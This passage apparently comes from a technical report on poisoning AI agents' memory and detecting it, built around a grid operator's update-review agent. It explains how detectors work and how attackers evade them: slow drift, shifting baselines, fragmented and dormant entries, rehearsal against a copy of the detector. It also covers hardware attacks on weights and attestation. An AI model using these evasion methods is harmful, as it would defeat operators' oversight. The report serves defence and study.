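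A computer's IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks work only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default setting, but a third attack, GPUBreach, works even when it is on.

These attacks flipped few bits, and error-correcting memory stopped them. In September 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, reported an attack that produced far more:

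| Attack | NVIDIA card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

As a defense, memory chips detect rows that a program accesses unusually often and refresh the rows next to them. Attackers get around this by also accessing decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks accessed the decoys about as often as the damaging rows, which wasted much of the effort. Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the chips refreshed threatened rows only about once every 72 regular refresh intervals. They also stopped the GPU from merging repeated requests, and could then access the damaging rows nearly 6.6 times as often as earlier attacks.

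NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defence. The hardware stores extra bits alongside the data, and Lin, Qu and colleagues believe each set of extra bits covers a block of 16 bytes. The hardware can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but it may miss three. In tests on four card models with error correction off, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three.

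With error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, each of which disabled the GPU until somebody reset it. They also took control of the system. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data.

Lin, Qu and colleagues tested only workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, and tried the attack with error correction enabled on only one of them. Large AI data centres often use high-bandwidth memory instead, so these numbers may not apply there. The attacker must also already be able to run a program on the GPU. The grid agent tests software that comes from outside, and a tampered update could contain a Rowhammer program. The operator should run those tests on a machine that can't reach the GPU holding the weights.

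Hashing the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals could reveal lasting changes, although a mismatch wouldn't prove an attack. In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that some defective chips pass factory tests and then make errors silently. If such a chip miscalculates, the weights stay the same and their hash still matches.

### When the checker's host is compromised

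Suppose the operator installs a program on the agent's host that hashes the memory store and weights every hour. The program reads each file through the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can defeat the check without breaking the hash function. The attacker can give the program a clean copy while the agent reads an altered one, replace the program with one that always reports a match, or change its list of approved hashes.

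Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) similarly points out that an attacker who can add code to the core of the operating system can switch off or bypass software that isolates one program from another.

Reinstalling the operating system may not remove malicious code, because firmware, the built-in code that starts and controls hardware, runs beneath it. Malicious firmware can survive even a new disk. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a separate processor on server motherboards that lets administrators manage a machine remotely. It can install firmware and change how the machine starts up.

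Thiergart and colleagues consider it essential that accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, because altered firmware could disable memory isolation, encryption and attestation. The accelerator would check the signature with keys built into the chip, so even an attacker with full control of the host couldn't install altered firmware. Their draft also requires a signature on every other program that runs on the accelerator. A compromised host could still run approved operations in a sequence that leaks data, and current commercial systems have no mechanism to prevent that.

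### Attestation and physical attacks

In attestation, hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, and another machine checks it. As the computer starts, each stage hashes the next before running it, from the firmware up to the operating system and the agent's program. A security chip combines these hashes as in a hash chain, so a program that loads later can't erase the record of an earlier one. The chip signs the result together with a fresh random number from the checking machine, so an attacker can't replay an old statement. If the result differs from the approved value, the operator can withhold the key that decrypts the agent's memory.

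Confidential computing adds an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that the arrangement depends on the hardware measuring the software correctly and keeping its signing key secret. A correctly attested agent would still retrieve the supplier's false sentence in June.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extracted such a signing key from a fully updated Intel server. They built a device that sits between the memory and the rest of the computer and records the encrypted data passing through. It cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, weeks after two other attacks on trusted execution environments.

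The attack works because Intel's server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text. When Intel's software signs a statement, it uses pieces of the secret key to look up values in a table. The researchers matched the encrypted text of each value to an entry in the table, and worked out the key from a single signature. With the key, they could sign false statements for any machine. They also ran an AI model with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation checks by presenting a statement from a GPU in another computer.

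An attacker might therefore be able to buy a similar server, extract its key, and use that key to make a compromised host look genuine, without entering the grid operator's building. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting statements only from a list of specific processors in secure locations. The attacker would then need both physical access to a listed machine and control of its operating system, which a maintenance contractor might have. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

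Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their protections. Thiergart and colleagues criticize the makers of commercial AI accelerators for also excluding physical attacks from their threat models. They add that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection may therefore undermine the GPU's.

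The draft standard calls for accelerators that control their own memory isolation and detect physical tampering, possibly erasing sensitive data when it occurs. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so a grid operator that buys servers now will have to rely partly on guards, locks and inspections to keep attackers away from the hardware.

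## How do detectors recognise a poisoned memory?

A grid operator with genuine hardware and valid signatures could still have the supplier's false sentence in its agent's memory. To find it, a detector needs some other clue, such as where the entry came from, how it affects the agent's reasoning, or what the agent does afterwards. Some detectors act before the agent stores an entry, some when it retrieves one, and some after something has gone wrong. Others watch the agent's behaviour. Most published results come from the detectors' own developers, few of whom tested against an attacker who knew how the detector worked.

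The simplest detectors read each entry by itself. *MemMorph* (2026), which presents an attack that makes agents choose the wrong tool, tested three of them. One rejected text to which a language model assigned a low probability, one was a small classifier trained on hostile text, and one used a separate model to pick out suspicious entries. The separate model did best and lowered the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still worked on more than half the tasks. The planted entries were fluent and looked like ordinary records of experience.

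The supplier's sentence would be at least as hard to spot, because plenty of software contacts a licence server and the claim becomes dangerous only when the agent reads it beside the June update. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) criticises existing filters for missing this combination of a harmless-looking request and a poisoned memory. A stricter filter would catch more such entries but also raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector flags. Newer detectors therefore use more information than the text of one entry.

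### Before storage

*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) checks each entry before the agent saves it, and either accepts it, holds it for a person to review, or quarantines it. It first gives the source a trust score *T*: 0 for an unverified outsider, 0.5 for a verified outsider or an unverified insider, and 1 for a verified insider. A classifier then gives the content a risk score *r*. The simplest classifier gives an ordinary operational fact 0.10, a request to suppress alerts 0.80, and a claim of authority 0.90.

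The program also has a map of how the parts of the operator's system depend on one another. From this it works out *S*, the share of components that the entry could affect, and *A*, the share of those components (weighted by importance) that the writer has no permission to change. It then estimates the damage *D* to the system's security:

D = r × p × (1 − T) × S × (1 + A)

Here *p* runs from 0.3 for a temporary entry to 1 for a permanent one. The overall risk is:

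R = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30r + 0.20A + 0.15 min(5D, 1) + 0.10S

The program quarantines any entry with an *R* of 0.70 or more, and any entry from an unverified outsider regardless of its score. It accepts an entry only if it has an *R* of at most 0.30 and a *T* above 0.5, and meets other conditions. It sends most other entries to a person.

MemSentry's treatment of the supplier's sentence depends on whom the operator's software records as the source. If the software records the website as an unverified outsider, MemSentry quarantines the sentence, along with every true statement from the same site. If it records the supplier as a verified partner, a person reviews the sentence. But if it records the agent as a trusted source, *T* is 1 and *D* is 0. For a permitted note that affects one component in 20, *R* is then 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.035. MemSentry would accept the note unless the operator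 had marked the substation controller as critical, in which case a person would review it. In all of these cases, the decision depends on labels for the source and the equipment, because nothing in the sentence itself looks risky.

Roy and Basu had GPT-4 write 1,000 entries: 400 harmless, 300 sensitive enough that a person ought to review them, and 300 attacks. They trained the classifiers on 700 entries and tested them on the other 300. With the best classifier, MemSentry handled 91.7 per cent of the test entries correctly. It quarantined all 90 attacks and accepted all 120 harmless entries, a false-positive rate of zero. The published scores imply that it sent 65 of the 90 sensitive entries to review, quarantined 14 and accepted 11.

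The perfect detection rate is weak evidence of the classifiers' quality because it follows from the rule about unverified outsiders. All four classifiers achieved it, including a simple list of text patterns. The program never quarantines anything verified insiders write, because with *T* at 1, *R* can't exceed 0.60. Roy and Basu intended this, and the program sends dangerous-looking entries from insiders to review.

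That leaves the classifier to decide what looks dangerous, and it is poor at fine distinctions. Roy and Basu wrote ten pairs of nearly identical requests that called for different decisions. In one pair, an engineer asks the agent to remember a new importance rating for a server, but only one request has the owner's approval attached. No classifier judged both requests correctly in more than three pairs. Nobody else appears to have tested MemSentry, and Roy and Basu did not test it against an attacker who knew its rules. Such an attacker would have good reason to steal a verified account first.

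Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that checks memory entries before they are stored and again when they are retrieved. They found malicious entries harder to detect when worded as plain statements of fact than as instructions. A-MAC, a rival filter, let such statements into memory 84 per cent of the time on average. With both of AM-Sentry's checks, the attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time on three of the models tested. Llama, another model they tested, tended to reject legitimate entries as well as malicious ones.

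### At retrieval: signs of coordination

An attacker may plant several copies of a false claim so that it outweighs the true ones. Entries planted together often share a writer, a time and a session. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for these similarities in the metadata of the entries that the agent retrieves together, usually four at a time.

In the paper's example, the agent has to say whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. One writer added three of the four retrieved entries within four seconds in a single session, and gave the answer as yes in all three. The fourth entry is a genuine definition. The table compares this batch with four harmless notes that the grid agent might write during one update review.

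| Feature | Calculation | Sandwich attack | Harmless notes from one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst in time | Share of pairs written close together | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Shared writer | 1 − (different writers / entries) | 1 − 2/4 = 0.50 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
| Shared session | Largest share of entries from one session | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

MemShield combines the features into a score between 0 and 1 and flags the batch if the score exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of clean batches stay below. The sandwich batch scored 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78.

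If a batch passes, a language model estimates the probability that each entry is malicious, and MemShield takes the highest of these estimates. To set the threshold for this second test, the researchers ran the model on *N* = 30 clean batches and chose a target error rate α of 5 per cent. A statistical method called conformal prediction then limits the false-positive rate, on average, as long as future clean batches resemble those 30:

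false-positive rate ≤ α + 1/(N + 1) = 0.05 + 1/31 ≈ 0.082

The tests covered four open models, three retrieval methods, four datasets and two kinds of coordinated attack. MemShield caught 99 per cent of the poisoned batches and flagged 9.6 per cent of the clean ones. The metadata test alone also caught 99 per cent, so the language model added little or nothing to detection. The language model alone caught 38 per cent. One of the four models, Mistral-7B, rated so many entries as almost certainly malicious that the calibration pushed its threshold to the maximum, and it then caught nothing.

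The measured false-positive rate of 9.6 per cent exceeds the 8.2 per cent limit, although Deshmukh and Das claim in the abstract of the same work that the results fall within it. The rate is probably higher because the limit covers only the language model's test, while the metadata test adds its own false alarms. The rate also exceeded 10 per cent in 23 of the 48 combinations of model, retrieval method and dataset.

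These are the developers' own results, but their tests included attackers who knew how the detector worked. Detection fell to 73 per cent when the attackers used several writers, and to 47 per cent when they disguised all three features.

MemShield would miss the supplier's note, because a single entry shares nothing suspicious with the others in its batch. Deshmukh and colleagues say such entries are outside its scope. MemShield would also raise many false alarms on the grid agent's notes, because the agent writes them all itself and often writes several about one update within minutes. As the table shows, four such notes look more coordinated than the sandwich attack on every feature. If the operator raised the threshold enough to let them through, the sandwich attack would pass too. The operator could record each note's original source as its writer, which would help with one of the three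 features.

### At retrieval: conflicting conclusions

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the conclusions that different memories lead to. The agent's model writes a separate line of reasoning about the current request for each of the four memories it retrieves. The system then reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of things and relations. For the supplier's note, the chain might run from the installer to the licence server, then to expected behaviour, then to approval.

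A language model then writes a consensus plan based on all four chains and compares each chain with it. If a chain disagrees with the plan, the system withholds the memory behind that chain from the agent and stores the chain as a lesson. Before the agent acts, the system looks for lessons that resemble the agent's plan and makes the agent reconsider if it finds any. This is meant to stop a mistaken decision from becoming the precedent for the next one.

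Suppose three of the four notes retrieved in June record that earlier installers contacted no outside address. Each is a reason to hold the update, so A-MemGuard would probably reject the supplier's note because it conflicts with the other three. The result is much less certain if the other notes are about file sizes and test times. Those notes have no bearing on the new connection, so the supplier's note could shape the consensus.

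Wei and colleagues tested the system on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, against three kinds of attack. For direct edits to memory they used AgentPoison:

| Attack and task | Success without defence | Success with A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records | 100% | 6–36% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 28–54% | 18–43% |
| Attack through ordinary questions, as in MINJA | 66–67% | 23–26% |

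The headline claim of a reduction of more than 95 per cent refers to retrieval, an earlier stage of the health-record attack, where success fell from 100 to about 2 per cent or less. The attack as a whole still sometimes succeeded. The third kind of attack spread false information among several cooperating agents. Against this attack, A-MemGuard raised the share of tasks the agents completed from 80 to 95 per cent.

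Detection worked much better when there were more memories to compare. In one set of health-record tests, the attack succeeded 42 per cent of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4 per cent when it retrieved eight. Wei and colleagues also tried detection methods that needed less computation. One, which grouped the chains by similarity, could block every planted memory, but when set to do so it left the agent answering only 38 per cent of harmless questions correctly.

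Wei and colleagues report accuracy on harmless tasks instead of a false-positive rate, so an operator can't tell from their results how often the system discards a true memory. On health records, accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points in two of the four setups and barely changed in the other two. On general questions, accuracy rose in three of the four setups.

To explain why the method works, Wei and colleagues compared the relations found in harmless and malicious interactions across 17 kinds of task. Fewer than 1 per cent of the relations appeared in both. The overlap may be larger for a well-made false fact, because a true note about a new licence server would connect the same installer, server and approval as the false one.

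A-MemGuard also assumes that most of the retrieved memories are genuine. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, designed an attack to break this assumption. They planted false records of checks the agent had supposedly made, then added more records that cited the first ones as precedent. Once the false records were in the majority, they became the consensus, and A-MemGuard failed to stop the attack. The researchers were promoting a rival defence, and they assumed that the attacker could write to memory repeatedly. Even so, this was an outside test by people who knew how the detector worked, which is rare in this field.

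The opposite problem arises when there is nothing to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the comparison when the agent has only one record. The grid agent could easily face this problem when a supplier releases its first update.

### After a bad action

Operators often learn of a problem only when they see its effects. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful action and work back to the memories behind it. They replay the event once for each memory that the agent had retrieved, leaving out a different one each time:

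influence(m) = harm with m − harm without m

Harm is 1 if the agent takes the bad action and 0 if it doesn't. If the June review ends in approval with the supplier's note and in a hold without it, the note's influence is 1 − 0 = 1. A note about file sizes doesn't change the verdict, so its influence is 0.

MemAudit also compares entries across the whole memory. A second model looks for contradictions between entries on similar subjects, and an entry that contradicts many close neighbours gets a high structural score. After putting both scores on a common scale, MemAudit combines them:

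suspicion(m) = 0.6 × influence(m) + 0.4 × structural score(m)

MemAudit then removes the entries with the highest totals. The supplier's note might not contradict any other entry, since it describes future versions and the older notes describe past ones, but its influence would still give it one of the highest totals. MemAudit has the best chance of any detector here of finding the note, but only after somebody has noticed that the June approval was a mistake.

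Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA. On multiple-choice questions, the attack's success fell from 70 to 0 per cent with GPT-4o and from 50 to 0 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek it fell from 70 to 10 per cent in the main results, although another part of the paper gives 0 per cent for what appears to be the same test. On a shopping site, where the attacker tried to steer toothbrush shoppers to a particular brand, success fell from at least 80 per cent to zero with all three models. Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference.

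With either score alone, the attack still succeeded 28 to 50 per cent of the time. The balance between the scores mattered just as much, because the attack succeeded 19 to 43 per cent of the time at every weight tested other than 0.6. If the researchers chose 0.6 because it did best in these same tests, the results probably overstate how well the method works.

MemAudit stopped working when poisoned entries made up about a quarter of the memory. On the multiple-choice questions, attacks never succeeded when 20 per cent of entries were poisoned, but succeeded 40 to 70 per cent of the time at 25 per cent. With that many poisoned entries, removing one leaves others that support the same answer, and the poisoned entries are consistent with one another.

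An attacker is unlikely to write a quarter of the grid agent's memory, which grows by 730,000 entries a year. But two false entries might be enough, because the agent retrieves only the few that concern the installer. The agent could write the second one itself if, after approving the June update, it records that the licence-server connection was normal. If both notes appear in a later review, removing either leaves the other in place, so both could have an influence of 0.

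An operator can use MemAudit only if they can replay the event, which is easier if they logged what the agent retrieved. The only published results come from Tan and colleagues. They measured how often attacks succeeded, which doesn't show how many harmless memories the method deletes, and they didn't test the method against attackers who had adapted to it.

### In the sequence of tool calls

Detectors can also ignore the contents of memory and watch what the agent does. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, used only the log of tool calls. In the main attack, a poisoned memory tells the agent to send email to an outside address. The agent has to call its memory tool to get the address before it calls its email tool, so the log shows a recall followed by a send.

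This sequence appeared in all 289 successful attacks in the experiments where memory was the only source of the address. Leong also trained a classifier on 2,520 sessions with nine open models, using features such as the number and order of calls. It ranked a successful attack above a failed one 99 per cent of the time. But every session contained a poisoned memory, so the test didn't show whether the classifier could distinguish an attack from normal work. The features produced only 22 distinct patterns, and a lookup table of those patterns did as well as the classifier.

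An earlier version of the work, which first appeared in June 2026, recommended the sequence as a first filter. Leong has since withdrawn that recommendation because agents also recall something and then send an email during normal work. In tests on 13 models, the sequence appeared in 24.7 to 57.6 per cent of harmless sessions, and because real attacks are rare, most alarms would be false.

A check for outside recipients wrongly flagged all 129 legitimate business emails in the test, and the two checks combined still flagged 45 per cent of them.

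The detector also depends on how the agent gets its memories. The log records a recall when the agent calls a memory tool, but not when the software fetches entries automatically. Leong built a version of MINJA for each setup. The sequence appeared in all 80 successful attacks in which the agent called a memory tool, and in none of the 141 in which the software supplied the memory. Those 141 attacks covered only nine distinct situations, so Leong treats the comparison as suggestive.

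The supplier's note reaches the grid agent automatically, so a log of tool calls would show nothing unusual in June. The operator could use existing monitoring software to log each retrieval as a separate event, but the record would still look like that of an honest review, in which the agent retrieves some notes, runs its tests and approves the update.

Leong argues that an attacker who suppresses the sequence also breaks the attack, as long as the agent can get the address only through the memory tool. No other laboratory has confirmed the findings, and the training data came from the same experiments as an earlier paper by Leong. Some detectors avoid the problem of missing calls by using other evidence. *MemSAD* (Gowda, 2026), for example, checks the vectors that a memory store uses for retrieval for anomalies.

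### Harmless causes of anomalies

An anomaly by itself doesn't show what caused it. Several ordinary events at a grid operator could set off the detectors described above:

| Harmless event | What a detector might find | What could confirm the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator changes a policy and begins to allow outside connections during installation | New notes contradict many older ones and lead to different decisions | A signed change order from the responsible manager |
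| A new supplier joins | Dozens of notes from one source in an afternoon, with few older notes for comparison | The contract and contact details from the purchasing department |
| Engineers update the agent's model | Different wording, different choices about what to store, and tool calls in a new order | A deployment log with the date of the change |

A change of policy is the hardest of these for A-MemGuard. Most stored notes would reflect the old rule for some time, so the correct new note would be in the minority. The system might discard that note and keep its reasoning as a lesson in what not to do. An attacker who wanted to delay a security improvement could benefit from this without planting anything.

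A contradiction between memories is weak evidence of an attack, because stale and conflicting records evidently accumulate in ordinary use. Conflicts are common enough that some systems handle them as routine maintenance. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, adds confidence scores to an agent's records, links conflicting entries, and retires outdated ones. Agents using it outperformed those using the strongest rival memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks.

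A model update can change the detector as well as the agent. Deshmukh and colleagues gave four models the same instructions for judging entries, and detection rates ranged from 0 to 64 per cent. If an operator replaces the model that acts as judge, the old threshold may no longer be valid. The metadata test was steadier, with a detection rate of about 99 per cent on all four models, because it doesn't rely on a model to judge the text.

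Operators can check for some harmless causes by comparing the time of an alarm with records the agent can't access. If the unusual notes began an hour after engineers installed a new model, the update is the likely cause. But a patient attacker might wait for an update, because staff would expect odd results then and might dismiss the alarms.

A memory may be poisoned even if the detector finds no anomaly. If the attacker planted false notes before the operator began monitoring, the detector may have learned to treat them as normal.

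No detector that looks only at the agent's memory and behaviour could tell whether the supplier's sentence is genuine. An honest supplier that really was moving to a new licence server could publish the same words on the same page, and the agent's note would have the same text, source label and effect on its reasoning. To check, somebody would have to call the supplier on a phone number that came from neither the website nor the agent's notes.

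## How well does detection work against a patient attacker?

A person can verify one entry with a phone call, but the grid agent writes 730,000 entries a year, so a detector is needed to select which ones to check. Hostile entries are so rare that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. A patient attacker can also study the detector and keep each step too small to trigger an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

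Suppose 5 of the year's entries are hostile. The detector catches 95 per cent of hostile entries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

real alarms = 0.95 × 5 = 4.75

false alarms = 0.01 × 729,995 ≈ 7,300

share of alarms that are real = 4.75 / (4.75 + 7,300) ≈ 0.065%

One person can handle the workload, since 20 alarms a day at ten minutes each take a little over three hours. But that person sees a real attack only about once in eleven weeks, after dismissing some 1,500 false alarms, and the supplier's sentence would look as ordinary as those did.

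Catching every hostile entry would raise the share only to 0.068 per cent. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 4.75 false ones a year:

false-positive rate = 4.75 / 729,995 ≈ 0.00065%

That is one mistake in about 154,000 harmless entries. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless entries, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that a detector meets the one-in-154,000 standard, the operator would need to test it on some 460,000 harmless entries without a false alarm. Roy and Basu's MemSentry raised no false alarms on 120 harmless entries, which is compatible with a rate as high as 2.5 per cent, or 18,000 false alarms a year at the grid operator.

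Leong did a similar calculation for the detector that flags a recall followed by an email. If 1 per cent of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85 per cent of its alarms would be real. In the grid example, only one entry in 146,000 is hostile.

### Drift below the tolerance

An attacker who wants to improve the agent's general opinion of a supplier can spread the work over months. One way to look for a small but lasting change is the cumulative-sum test, which adds up how far each day's measurement exceeds the normal level:

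S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the measurement on day *t*, *m* is its normal mean and *k* is a tolerance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

Suppose x_t counts the new notes that praise one supplier. The normal mean is 10, the tolerance is 2 and the threshold is 12. A hasty attacker plants five extra notes a day and a patient one plants a single extra note. Over the same five days, the test gives these results:

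| Day | Genuine notes | Total with 5 planted | S_t | Total with 1 planted | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 17 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 0 |

The hasty attacker sets off the alarm on day 5, after planting 25 notes. The patient attacker plants 1 note a day while the test subtracts a tolerance, *k*, of 2, so the sum falls by 1 on an average day and keeps returning to zero. On average, drift accumulates only if it is larger than *k*. After a year, the patient attacker has planted 365 notes. A run of unusually high days could still push the sum over the threshold, but that would sometimes happen without an attacker too.

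If the operator lowered the tolerance to 0.5, the patient attacker's notes would set off the alarm after about 25 days, but so would a supplier whose releases had really become slightly better. The attacker could also slow down to one note every three days and still plant about 120 in a year. With no tolerance, ordinary variation would eventually push the sum over any threshold.

### Changing what counts as normal

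The test also depends on the mean, *m*. Businesses change, so an operator may recalculate *m* every month from the previous month's notes. An attacker can then plant one extra note a day in the first month, two in the second, and so on. The daily count never exceeds the latest mean by more than about 1, so the sum stays near zero. By the end of the year, the agent is writing 22 favourable notes a day instead of 10, and the test has not flagged the increase.

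With the mean fixed at 10, the same attack would set off the alarm in the third month. The operator could therefore run a second test against the original mean, though that test would also flag every legitimate change of the past year.

Some defences learn from attacks, which gives an attacker another way to exploit them. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on SED, a defence that writes its own security rules after observing harmful behaviour. Without touching the stored rules, the attacker carries out a genuine attack that causes SED to write a faulty rule. The rule blocks that attack but also causes a lasting failure of availability, meaning the agent can no longer do some of its legitimate work. At the grid operator, an attacker could send a clumsily tampered update in a supplier's name so that the defence learns to hold everything from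 that supplier, including urgent security fixes.

### Attacks that develop over time

A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. In a September 2026 article for The Conversation, the Regina researcher describes four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor triggers could get past checks that looked at one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions.

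In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack developed. A cumulative-sum test would handle this pattern badly, because every quiet day lowers the sum. The two researchers conclude that testers should follow an agent across a whole sequence of interactions. The article supports watching for longer, but it gives no detection or false-positive rates, so it doesn't show how much an operator would gain.

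### Fragments and dormant entries

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well defences cope with attacks that look harmless when the agent stores them. It is a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases, separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. One of its authors works at the research institute of China's State Grid.

The cases fall into three groups. A direct attack puts the whole falsehood in one entry, such as a claim that a company's software has moved to an address the attacker controls. A fragmented attack splits the falsehood across several entries, with separate entries for the claims that the company has two systems, that the new one is faster, and that it is at a particular address. A dormant entry has no effect until a certain task comes up. An example is an instruction to send a hidden copy of the monthly financial report to an outside address.

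Gao and colleagues tested ten models and three ways of storing memories, with the agent retrieving three entries for each task. Without a defence, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 62.6 per cent of tests. The rate was 66.9 per cent for GPT-5, compared with 54.7 per cent for the older GPT-4o. The table shows the attacks' average success rates against some of the defences.

| Defence | Direct | Fragmented | Dormant | All |
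|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Lower ranking for entries from less trusted sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Filter for unfamiliar words and addresses | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Check for conflicts with trusted entries | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model that judges each new entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Source ranking, unfamiliarity filter and conflict check together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

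The conflict check stopped about nine in ten of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but fewer than two in three of the dormant ones. Like the supplier's sentence, dormant entries and fragments look harmless when they arrive, and a filter that checks them at the point of storage has no access to the later task or the missing pieces that will make them harmful.

A fragmented attack works only if the agent retrieves all the pieces together. Under the storage filters, 39 per cent of fragmented attacks entered memory but failed at retrieval because some pieces were missing. When the agent did retrieve the full set, the fragments influenced its response in 84 per cent of cases. The source ranking only had to push one piece out of the top three to stop a fragmented attack, which explains why it worked so well against fragments and so poorly against other attacks.

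Fragments can also be easier to trace after an attack than the duplicates that can defeat MemAudit, because removing either half of a two-part attack weakens it. The published averages imply that removing one fragment of a pair had about two thirds of the effect of removing both.

Other researchers have built attacks of both kinds. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes measuring how much each retrieved memory changes a deployed agent's behaviour, cites several. One, Trojan Hippo, plants memories that become active only when a sensitive topic comes up. Another, MemCollusion, combines fragments that are harmless separately.

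Gao and colleagues wrote their cases in advance and didn't adjust them to get past each defence, so a patient attacker could probably achieve more than the table shows.

### Rehearsal against a copy

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can keep rewriting an entry until it passes, without setting off a single alarm at the target. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of drafts, and each draft has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of *n* drafts passes is:

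1 − 0.95^n

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of an attacker's drafts, and the result for each draft is independent of the others. An attacker who tests 45 drafts on a private copy of the detector has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that it misses. Sending the same 45 drafts to the live agent would raise about 43 alarms. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector works against an attacker who can practise.

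For some detectors, reading the published rules is enough. The conflict check that Gao and colleagues tested gives each new entry a risk score:

risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

Here *a* is the share of words that the entry has in common with a trusted one, *s* shows whether the two differ in details such as addresses, and *u* shows whether the entry uses words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects entries that score above 0.58. The supplier's sentence about a licence server gives no address and uses none of those words, so *s* and *u* are both 0. Its score can't exceed 0.45, so the check would accept it whatever the agent already has in memory.

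Keeping the detector secret helps, but it is a weak basis for defence against a state. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* presents DREAM, a defence that probes an agent's memories and looks for unstable responses. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knew the details of the probe could tune poisoned memories to remain stable. It argues that this would take a much stronger attacker than those in current research, who can usually only send questions or make limited changes to memory. Assuming such a limited attacker may be reasonable for a shopping assistant, but an APT with access to the operator's network could copy the detector.

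Gowda tried to prove that attackers can't evade MemSAD without making their attack less effective. The detector ties a memory entry's anomaly score to its retrieval score, so making an entry look less suspicious in small, continuous steps also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. The proof doesn't cover replacing a word with a synonym, which changes the entry in a single jump. An improved version of MemSAD also compares short sequences of letters, but this only partly closes the gap.

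### What the defences cost

Nearly everything an agent stores is harmless, so most of a defence's effect falls on legitimate work. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured that effect by running four simple defences on conversations without attacks. The test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations and 255 questions about them, with three runs for each defence.

| Defence | Harmless items blocked | Extra tokens |
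|---|---|---|
| Search for eight suspicious text patterns | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Block text that doesn't come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Model judges each turn before storage | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 1.5% |
| Model judges each memory at retrieval | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | 3.0% |
| All four together | 9 of 2,250 turns and 1.3% of memories | 4.5% |

The defences appear to have little effect on accuracy. None caused a detectable loss, although the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points and could hide a loss of one or two. An earlier version of the work reported that the check at retrieval lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from a change of model between the two conditions, and that the other 1.5 could have been chance.

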